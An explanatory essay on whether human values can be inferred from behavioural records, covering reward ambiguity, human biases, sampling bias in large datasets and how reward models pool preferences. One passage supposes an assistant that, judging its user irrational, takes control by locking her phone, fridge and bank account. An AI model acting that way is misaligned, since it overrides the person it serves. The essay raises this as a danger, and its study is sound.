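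The reply holds even for some changes in circumstances. Suppose the cost of moving house rises by a known amount. This subtracts the same number from both of Erik's possible rewards for moving, and they still predict the same behaviour because they still differ only by shaping. The two rewards can predict different behaviour when the consequences of an action change, as they did after the ban. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules suit the conditions they live under, so a change of government policy will alter those rules.

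Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far an agent's past behaviour constrains its behaviour in a new environment. They write about AI systems, but their results do not depend on how the agent's mind works. Their main assumptions make the observer's task easier. They assume that the observer sees what the agent decides and how well each decision turns out by the agent's own standard. They also assume that the agent picks whatever it believes is best, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. The observer therefore knows what the agent wants, but not why the agent thinks its decisions have the effects they do.

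In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and knows exactly how well each works in its patients. Doctors then consider using the system for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two fifths of the original patients had this level naturally, and the data show how they responded, but not how the other three fifths would respond if a drug brought them to the same level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the original data perfectly. In one, B would help 80% of patients on the second drug and A would help 20%. In the other, B would help 40% and A would help 80%. Nobody can tell from the system's behaviour which model it has learned, or therefore which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug.

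The paper scores how much better one treatment looks to the system than the other, from −1 to 1, and calculates the lowest score the data allow. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest score is above zero.

| The new environment and what the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, system's beliefs match the data | −0.4 | −0.8 |
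| Second drug, system's beliefs may be slightly off | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Second drug, system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the doctors' good results at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure level instead of 40% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed, but the observer doesn't know how | −1 | −1 |

None of the values is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases. In the last row, past behaviour gives no information about what the system will do. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculations already use exact frequencies, but Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments tighten the bounds. Prediction also tends to be easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

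The table makes the results look worse than they are. In the first row, the data exclude part of the range, and with other frequencies they could exclude one of the treatments. But some questions about an agent's beliefs stay open whatever it does. For example, Bellot and colleagues ask whether the system believes that a patient would have done equally well if she had belonged to another group, which is one definition of fairness. They prove that no pattern of decisions can rule out this belief.

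### Situations that nobody has recorded

So far the observer has known how people behave in every situation. Cao and colleagues justify this by assuming each situation comes up infinitely often. That is a reasonable idealisation in Erik's two-situation world, but real situations differ in many ways. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features are enough to describe a moment in someone's life, such as whether it is raining, whether she is late and whether there is a child in the car. Those 40 features define 2⁴⁰ situations, or about 1.1 trillion.

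Even if every record came from a different situation, a billion records would cover less than 0.1% of these situations, and one from every person alive would cover about 0.7%. Real records overlap heavily because people face ordinary situations far more often than emergencies. Collecting more records wouldn't keep up with a more detailed description either, since adding ten features would multiply the number of situations by about a thousand.

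A model therefore has to generalise from the situations it has seen to the ones it hasn't. The usual weighted sum of features needs only 40 weights instead of 1.1 trillion separate numbers, and a few thousand varied records might be enough to estimate the weights well. It needs so few only because it assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. If being late matters a great deal on most days but not at all when someone is hurt, the weighted sum will get the emergency wrong, and a billion records of ordinary mornings won't reveal the error.

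More flexible models such as neural networks can represent these exceptions, but they still need some basis for choosing between them where there are no data. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues showed that some popular methods don't determine the value of actions in situations the person never visited. Suppose Marta has never come across an injured cyclist on her commute. A model in which she only dislikes delays would fit every trip she has made, and so would a model in which she also gives great weight to a stranger's life. If she did come across an injured cyclist, the first model would predict that she drives on, and the second that she stops.

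## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

So far we have mostly assumed that people choose well, apart from random noise. But people also forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge how long a job will take, and anyone who wants to know their values has to separate these mistakes from what they want. To isolate this difficulty, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer only has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, in any reasonable form. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

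The table covers every situation, so it contains far more than all the behavioural records in the world. An observer could use it to imitate the person perfectly, but the imitation would repeat the person's mistakes. Building a machine that does better requires identifying which parts of the behaviour to leave out, and a model's accuracy doesn't help with that. Christiano thinks a crude model of error can be good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

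### Two accounts of a late night

Nadia takes her phone to bed. On 80% of nights she scrolls for an hour and is tired the next day, and on the other 20% she goes straight to sleep. Under the softmax rule, she values scrolling about 1.4 more than going straight to sleep when she decides.

On one account, the hour on the phone is worth 3 to her and feeling rested tomorrow is worth 1.6. She wants the phone more, and on most nights she gets what she wants. On another account, the phone is worth 3 and feeling rested is worth 4, so she would be better off asleep by her own standards. But she is present-biased, so she gives too little weight to anything that comes later. At bedtime she counts tomorrow's rest at only 0.4 of its value (0.4 × 4 = 1.6), so the phone is again ahead by 1.4.

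Watching her for more nights would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which account is right, because whatever she does each night is equally probable under both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that could turn off her wifi at eleven should leave it on if the first account is right, but might help her by turning it off if the second is.

We could watch her at a different time of day. Suppose that at noon she can set a lock that will block the phone at bedtime. At noon the phone and rest are both in the future, so present bias shrinks the value of both, to 1.2 for the phone and 1.6 for rest. The second account therefore predicts that she will set the lock on about 60% of days, while the first predicts about 20%.

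If Nadia sets the lock on 60% of days, the first account is wrong as it stands but easy to repair. Perhaps at noon she is thinking about the sort of person she ought to be, and this makes her overrate a good night's sleep. Setting the lock is then the mistake, and what she does at midnight shows what she wants. The repaired account fits her behaviour at both times as well as its rival does.

### Any want fits any behaviour

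Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such a repair is always possible. Like Christiano, they assume an observer who knows the person's whole policy, including what Nadia would do with a lock, on holiday or in a house without wifi. In the previous section, changing the environment could separate the reward functions that fitted Erik's behaviour because we assumed that he chose well. Without an assumption about how people plan, observing more environments may not help.

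In the equation p(R) = π, the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π. Any reward function can fit Nadia's behaviour, because one possible planner ignores R and returns her actual policy whatever she wants. She might want above all to be a cellist, for example, even though she has never touched a cello. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward function until somebody makes an assumption about the planner. The proof uses policies that fix one action in each situation, but these can imitate random ones, so it also covers Nadia's 80%.

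The story about the cello is too contrived for anyone to believe. But most of the paper argues that we can't rule out such stories the way scientists routinely do, by preferring simpler explanations.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They construct three explanations that are absurd and very short. Applied to Nadia, they look like this:

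| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her wants and returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always wants to do exactly what she is doing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

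If a planner and reward function fit Nadia's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of that description and a line or two of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can get. A sensible friend's account of Nadia could be as short as these, but not much shorter.

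Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the friend's account is much longer. It has to specify how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the arguments for it are qualitative.

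Their result about reversed wants doesn't need the conjecture. Take any planner and reward function, change the sign of every reward, and swap the planner for one that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program. If Nadia wants to be rested but is biased towards her phone, an equally accurate and almost as simple explanation is that she wants to be exhausted and is bad at achieving it. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, the version with both signs flipped would be nearly as simple.

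Opposite wants can also lead to the same action without a perverse planner. In another example from the paper, a poker player holds a full house that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. We could watch her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many assumptions to interpret other people's behaviour.

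The simplicity argument has a gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the friend's whole account of Nadia is the single character 0 and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like flipping a sign or picking the largest of several numbers take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But the gap is hard to exploit, because you would already need to know a lot about what humans want to design a language that favours the right account of it.

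They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but one could build others that spread the complexity between the two.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Regret measures how much worse things turn out than they could have, according to the person's true reward function. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant must decide only whether to turn off Nadia's wifi. The worst possible regret is 2, when she gets −1 and could have had 1. An assistant that knows nothing about what she wants risks a regret of 2 whichever option it chooses. If it decides by tossing a coin, its expected regret is at most 1.

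Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in a similar problem, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour. Since every reward function is compatible with what Nadia does, her behaviour can't rule out the one for which the assistant does this badly. But this is a worst-case bound for an assistant that assumes nothing about how people plan, and nobody is likely to build such an assistant.

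### What counts as a mistake

Deciding what counts as a want or a mistake takes a **normative assumption**, which observation alone cannot supply. We could make at least two about Nadia. We could assume that the plans she makes in advance show what she wants, so picking up the phone at midnight is a lapse and the assistant should enforce the lock. Or we could assume that her choices at the time show what she wants, because she only knows at midnight how tired she is and how much she is enjoying herself. Setting the lock is then like making a New Year's resolution, and the assistant should let her remove it.

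Both assumptions fit everything Nadia does, and most of us use each sometimes. We tend to side with the earlier self when someone who has quit smoking asks for a cigarette, and with the later self when someone enjoys a party they had been dreading. Asking Nadia would give us one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and she might answer differently at noon and at midnight.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This gives them hope, since a few such assumptions and enough data might be sufficient to infer the rest. But people agree only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about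 the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may think he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts what he would do in a wide range of imaginary situations, so a standard method would not reject it even after seeing infinitely many of them. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

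Steinhardt and Evans describe a normative assumption, proposed by several writers, that people's decisions tend to be closer to their true values when they put more effort into them, for example by thinking longer, consulting experts or trying out the options. If so, we would only need to predict what people would choose after sufficient reflection. Christiano has made proposals along these lines, but turning them into practical and safe algorithms remains difficult.

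A machine that sees too many mistakes in what people do can also be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine trying to maximise an irrational person's reward function would do better by taking control away from the person. An assistant that was sure Nadia was present-biased could justify locking her phone, then her fridge and her bank account.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour assume the softmax rule or something similar. A model is misspecified if its assumptions about how people choose are false, and Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen. The model may be wrong about what people believe, as in the previous section. It may also be wrong about which actions were available, and infer that a person strongly prefers to avoid something he was never able to do. Or it may treat a reflex as a choice, as when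 a pilot hits back at someone who has attacked him.

More data can make a misspecified model assign a higher probability to a false conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person who cared enough would do it on the first day, since finishing early is slightly better. After six days of delay, a model that assumed rational choice with softmax noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate returned almost to its starting value, because the model now treated the whole episode as noise. A second model, which allowed for her overvaluing immediate rewards, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

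Choosing whichever model predicts best may not solve the problem either. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100, a model in which he enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that has his goal right but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily score lower. Their predictions would differ more if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would predict that he keeps doing the boring work.

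These examples don't show how accurate a model of people needs to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found one discouraging answer and one encouraging one. The discouraging answer applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any finite record and any assumed model, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The imaginary person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the record, which they consider unlikely in practice.

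The encouraging answer requires people's choices to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The formal condition is called strong log-concavity, and under it

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the person's real ones, measured by KL divergence. The constant c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the best ones. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so small improvements in psychology would bring small improvements in the inferred wants. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

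They tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and on ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The real players tended to underestimate gravity and crash too early. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually mixed in more of the behaviour they had learned from the real players. The inferred position of the landing pad got closer to the true position as they mixed in more.

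This is a good reason to keep improving models of people, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would single out one reward function, and they treat the ambiguity as a separate question. They could also measure the error in their model because they knew where the landing pad was. We can't do that for Nadia, because the calculation uses the model's predictions for her true wants, which we don't know. If being rested is worth 4 to her, a model in which she plans well predicts that she will choose the phone on 27% of nights, which is far too low. If it is worth 1.6, the same model predicts 80%, which is exactly right.

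### Learning the mistakes from data

One could try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the rewards. Their subjects were simulated people who moved around a grid containing rewards and penalties. Some were overconfident that their moves would succeed, some were underconfident, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Others gave in to nearby temptations, and still others foresaw that they would give in and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid them.

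The researchers assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on similar grids. This was not enough to work out what the person wanted, because someone who maximizes one set of rewards behaves exactly like someone who minimizes the opposite set. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. The first was that people are close to rational, so the researchers trained the network to plan perfectly before showing it any biased behaviour. The second was that the researchers already know what people want in some tasks, so the network can learn people's biases from those tasks and apply what it learned to others.

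Rohin Shah described the results to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. The team scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly for it and measuring how much of the true reward the plan earned. Without either further assumption, the average score was about zero, the same as for a random reward function. With either one, the method did slightly better than a version of the same network that had learned to expect rational or softmax behaviour. Knowing the rewards for half of the tasks was only a little better on average than assuming that people were close to rational, which surprised Shah. But the network's imprecise planning lost more reward than learning the biases gained, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people would have done better.

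A better network might remove that loss, but it would still need one of the assumptions. Filan suggested that experimenters could know what people want by paying them in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning. This works only if people treat a doubled chance as twice as good, and misjudging chances is one of the biases in question. The biases would also have to carry over from one task to another, but Shah and colleagues admit that people's biases probably differ between tasks, so a researcher who learned how Nadia handles lottery tickets might still not know how she decides at midnight.

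Shah told Filan he had since come to see the softmax rule as a fairly reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. Its weakness is that it treats a systematic mistake as either something the person wants or a very unlikely series of random errors. He also said he was not at all convinced the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI.

### When people do not notice

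So far the mistakes have been in how people plan, but people can also fail to see a difference between their options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies raters who compare two answers from a language model. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the logarithm of the odds of choosing answer A equals the difference in reward. Xing replaces it with

log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

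Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers that the rater would see after careful thought. β is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is any default tendency, such as picking the first or the more familiar-looking answer. If raters split evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may be fluent but subtly misleading and nobody took the time to notice.

Xing proves that ratings alone can't separate the three quantities. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed percentages exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in each comparison will fit, given the right levels of attention. Neither more ratings nor a larger network would help. Under the same formula, Nadia's 1.4 in favour of the phone could also be a habit worth 2.4, partly offset by a real preference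 for sleep worth 1.

If attention varies, the standard formula can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's faults are easy to see next to B. If every pair gets the same number of ratings, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because of its large win over C.

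Some evidence suggests that real votes depart from the standard formula. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and found that whatever scores the 32 models were given, a mismatch this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the departure was small, and it could have come from pooling different people and questions rather than from inattention.

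Xing proposes getting raters to pay more attention to the comparisons that matter, and measuring something besides their choices. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to tell which answer is better, so a few careful ratings can be worth more than many hasty ones. Response times may also help. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, while their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. But judging angles is much simpler than judging values, and if Nadia hesitated before picking up her phone, we would still have to decide what the hesitation meant.

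### Whether there is a true preference to find

Everything so far assumes that Nadia really does prefer either the phone or sleep. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this kind of assumption in 2016. Many economists had responded to evidence of inconsistent choices by trying to remove the errors and recover the consistent preferences underneath. The three argued that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in the inner agent. If the same mind produces Nadia's choices at noon and at midnight in response to different circumstances, there may be no further fact about whether she really prefers the phone or sleep.

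Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people often work out what they want only when someone asks, using whatever happens to be on their minds. This would explain why an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for a box of chocolates. The buyer may have had no correct price in mind for the number to distort. Christiano also allows for this possibility. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the easy goal inference problem wasn't well defined than to solve it.

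I think the best reply is to settle for an incomplete set of preferences, because some wants don't depend on the circumstances. When Shah used eating cake as an example of short-term bias, Filan objected that people who eat cake also wear seatbelts, which is already plenty of evidence that they want to stay alive. Shah answered that a model that assumes perfect rationality could infer that people mind dying in a car crash but not dying of whatever cake causes. That conclusion fits the behaviour, but it requires a separate want for each cause of death. Most people would reject it because they assume that someone who wants to live wants to live whatever the threat. This is a normative assumption too, but it is much less controversial than any assumption about whether Nadia's preferences at noon or at midnight should take precedence.

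An observer could therefore keep only the conclusions that hold under every normative assumption people seriously defend. Nadia would probably say at both noon and midnight that she would rather sleep well than lie awake with a dead battery, so the observer can be confident of that preference without deciding which answer to trust. The observer can leave open whether she prefers the phone or sleep. Asking her to reflect on that choice raises the same problem of which answer to trust, because she might reach one answer after a week of sleeping well and another after a week of watching good videos.

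## What adding more people changes

Nadia is one person, but the claim about billions of humans covers everyone. Adding people to the data reduces random error, but it creates problems that one person's record doesn't have. The people in the data may differ from those missing from it, and they want different things from one another.

### A billion people worth 5,700

Suppose a company wants to know how many of the world's eight billion people would rather hear bad medical news bluntly than gently. The true share is half, and the company has answers from a billion users of its app. But people who prefer bluntness are slightly more likely to use the app, so the company has answers from 12.67% of them and 12.33% of everyone else. The share in its data is 50.66%, about two thirds of a percentage point too high. A random sample of about 5,700 people would typically be as accurate.

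Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains this loss with a formula for the error in any average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number of people in the data. σ, the standard deviation, measures how much people's answers vary. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. For the company, ρ is 0.005, the square root is √7 ≈ 2.65 and σ is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.0066. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, so the two are equally accurate when

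m = n / ((N − n) × ρ²) = 1 / (7 × 0.005²) ≈ 5,714

The same calculation works for other amounts of data:

| People in the data, out of 8 billion | Equivalent random sample if ρ = 0.005 | Equivalent random sample if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 506 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 5,714 | 57 |
| 4 billion | 40,000 | 400 |
| 7 billion | 280,000 | 2,800 |

Doubling the company's data to two billion people would raise the equivalent sample to about 13,300. Halving ρ without adding users would raise it to about 22,900.

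A correlation of 0.005 is far larger than random sampling would typically produce, which is around 1/√N, or about 0.00001 for eight billion people. Meng compares random sampling to tasting a well-stirred soup, where a spoonful is enough however large the pot. Without random sampling, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. The usual margin of error for a billion answers is 0.003 percentage points, so the company's estimate would look extremely precise but miss the truth by about 200 times that margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

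The company can't measure ρ from its own records, because they don't include the people who stayed away. It could give more weight to groups with too few users, which often reduces the error. But to remove the error, it would need to know how likely each person was to end up in the data, and companies rarely know this for records they didn't design.

Meng used the 2016 US presidential election to see how large ρ can be, because survey answers could be checked against the result. In a large survey run by political scientists, ρ was about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump, who were slightly less likely to say how they planned to vote. Meng guessed that all the polls before the election might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the combined polls would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, with a margin of error of 5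 percentage points. A random sample of 2.3 million would have a margin of error of 0.06 points.

The formula also shows when to trust a large dataset. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey that only 60% of people answer. The larger dataset gives the better average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Most behavioural records cover far less than 80% of humanity. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which examines passively collected data in complex social systems, also concludes that more data is a poor substitute for better data.

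### Surveys that overcounted vaccinations

During the US vaccination campaign of 2021, the government counted doses, so survey estimates of uptake could be checked. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the official counts with two very large surveys' estimates of how many adults had had a first dose. One survey recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, had about 75,000 per round. By May, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high. A sample of 250,000 would ordinarily have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey was no more accurate for estimating national uptake than a random sample of about 10 people.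 An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by more careful methods, gave reliable estimates.

The problem was worse in India. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey had 25,000 responses a week and an average error of 37 points. A typical week's responses were only as informative as a random sample of two people. The respondents were 84% male, and 74% had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Weighting by age and gender reduced the male share only to 66% and didn't change the share of graduates. The correlation behind these errors was about 0.004, slightly smaller than the one in the app example.

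A smaller telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians a week had an average error of 14 points. This was much better, but it was still only as accurate as a random sample of nine people, so a careful design doesn't guarantee a good sample. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) checked 34 surveys in Germany against a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The estimates in 29 of them differed significantly from the benchmark, usually by being too high, and the median error was 9.8 points.

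Researchers could find these errors because they had an independent count. There is no official register of how many people value honesty more than kindness, so a similar error in records of people's values could go unnoticed.

### What a biased sample can still show

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who run the US Facebook survey, replied to an early draft of the criticism in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to track changes and compare places. A survey that is 17 points too high in both March and April still measures the change between them correctly.

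To test this, they ranked the states by vaccination rate. By early May, the survey's order had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the official one, where 1 means an identical order. By summer, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, far fewer than 250,000 but far more than 10. Yang and colleagues also found that the US survey measured changes over time and differences between women and men better than it measured the overall rate. This fits Meng's view that the quality of a dataset depends on the question.

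Records of a billion people might show that parents care more about safety than other people, even if they give a poor estimate of how much either group cares. But the comparison is reliable only if the data overstate concern for safety by a similar amount in both groups. If the records come from an app that attracts anxious parents and adventurous people without children, the comparison will be wrong too.

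Large datasets also help with rare groups. If one person in 10,000 has a particular illness, a random sample of 5,700 will probably include none of them or one, while a billion records might include 100,000. Those 100,000 may not be typical of people with the illness, but researchers can still compare them and see which wants they share. The figure of 5,700 measures how well the billion records estimate an average, so it would be a poor guide to how useful they are for finding rare wants.

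### Forty million decisions about crashes

A website called the Moral Machine produced one of the largest records of people's moral judgements. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site opened in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing somebody, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill a boy and two adults inside the car.

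Visitors usually saw 13 of these dilemmas in a session. The software generated one entirely at random and two about each of six subjects: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. It also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone would see the same one twice. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival.

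The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones, so the younger group survived in roughly three out of four of these choices. The preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was weak. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered a survey about themselves, none of the average preferences reversed with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion.

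Countries differed more noticeably. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Countries include | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | A much stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | The weakest preference for saving the young |
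| Southern | Latin America, France and some French territories | Stronger preferences for saving the young, women and fit people |

Awad and colleagues also found that people in countries with greater economic inequality made a bigger distinction between characters of high and low status. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

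Visitors chose to take part, so Meng's warning applies. The standard error on the 49-point preference for the young is only 0.08 points, but it measures random error, not whether visitors resembled their compatriots. The researchers argue that the country differences match other research on culture, which suggests the data are reliable. They also say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. Vincent Conitzer, a Duke University computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that who the right people are to make these decisions is an interesting question.

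Another objection is that clicking on imaginary deaths is poor evidence of what people value. A click has no consequences for the visitor, and the dilemmas left out much of what makes real emergencies hard. Visitors knew for certain who would die, and they never had to choose between a stranger and their own child. Awad and colleagues accept that opinions may change once self-driving cars kill real people whose names appear in the news.

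The objection is stronger against some uses of the data than others. The site asked what the car should do, so it recorded opinions about a rule for cars. A driver's reflex in a real crash would be worse evidence on that question, because the driver has no time to think about rules. But the clicks are weak evidence of how visitors treat older people in everyday life, or how much they would give up to protect them.

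Even a perfect record of these opinions wouldn't settle whose view should prevail. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled that cars should not distinguish between people by age. Most visitors to the Moral Machine disagreed, but Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow the visitors.

The clicks also don't determine how much each country should count. One country in the clustering analysis had 448,125 respondents and another had 101. Weighting people equally would make the first country count more than 4,000 times as much as the second, while weighting countries equally would make each respondent in the second count as much as thousands in the first.

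### Strong wants and weak ones

Suppose 100 colleagues share one office. Sixty would like music and 40 would like quiet. Each of the 60 prefers music by 1 unit, because it makes the afternoon a little more pleasant. Each of the 40 prefers quiet by 10 units, because they can't concentrate with music on.

If they vote, music wins by 60 to 40. A reward model trained on their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would also favour music, by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4. But if we average over all 100 colleagues, quiet wins easily:

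gain from music = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

gain from quiet = 0.4 × 10 = 4

Asking the colleagues again would not resolve this. If each of the 40 preferred quiet by only 1 unit, everyone would still make the same choices, but the average would favour music by 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank options by their average value to a mixed group of people.

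So far we have assumed that everyone always picks what they prefer. If the colleagues followed the softmax rule instead, the 60 would pick music only 73% of the time, while the 40 would pick quiet almost every time. Quiet would then win with 56% of all choices. We can infer something about how strongly people feel from how inconsistently they choose, but only if they are all equally erratic. A colleague who always chose according to a mild preference would look as if she cared a great deal, and she would influence the result more than a less consistent colleague whose preference was equally mild.

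The average also needs a unit that means the same thing for everybody. As Marta's case showed, a person's choices don't determine that unit, so we could multiply the music lovers' numbers by 10 and the numbers would still fit every choice they made. The average would then favour music by 6 to 4. We could get a common unit by asking how much each colleague would pay to get their way, but that would give rich colleagues more weight than poor ones.

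The office could also choose the option that is least bad for whoever likes it least, or play music three days out of five. These are all rules for combining what people want, and a record of what the 100 colleagues want doesn't show which rule to use. The colleagues could vote on the rule, but they would first have to agree on how to count that vote.

### The rule hidden in a reward model

Anyone who trains a single reward model on many people's choices is using a pooling rule, even if they never chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues work out which rule it is. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. In the office, the hidden context is who made each choice. In other cases, it might be the day of the week, a rater's mood or the instructions the rater received.

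If all pairs of options come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an option to each alternative. Suppose the colleagues can also work with the windows open, which lets in traffic noise. The 60 rank music first, then quiet, then traffic, while the 40 rank quiet first, then traffic, then music.

| Option | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
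|---|---|---|
| Music | 60% over quiet, 60% over open windows | 60% |
| Quiet | 40% over music, 100% over open windows | 70% |
| Open windows | 40% over music, 0% over quiet | 20% |

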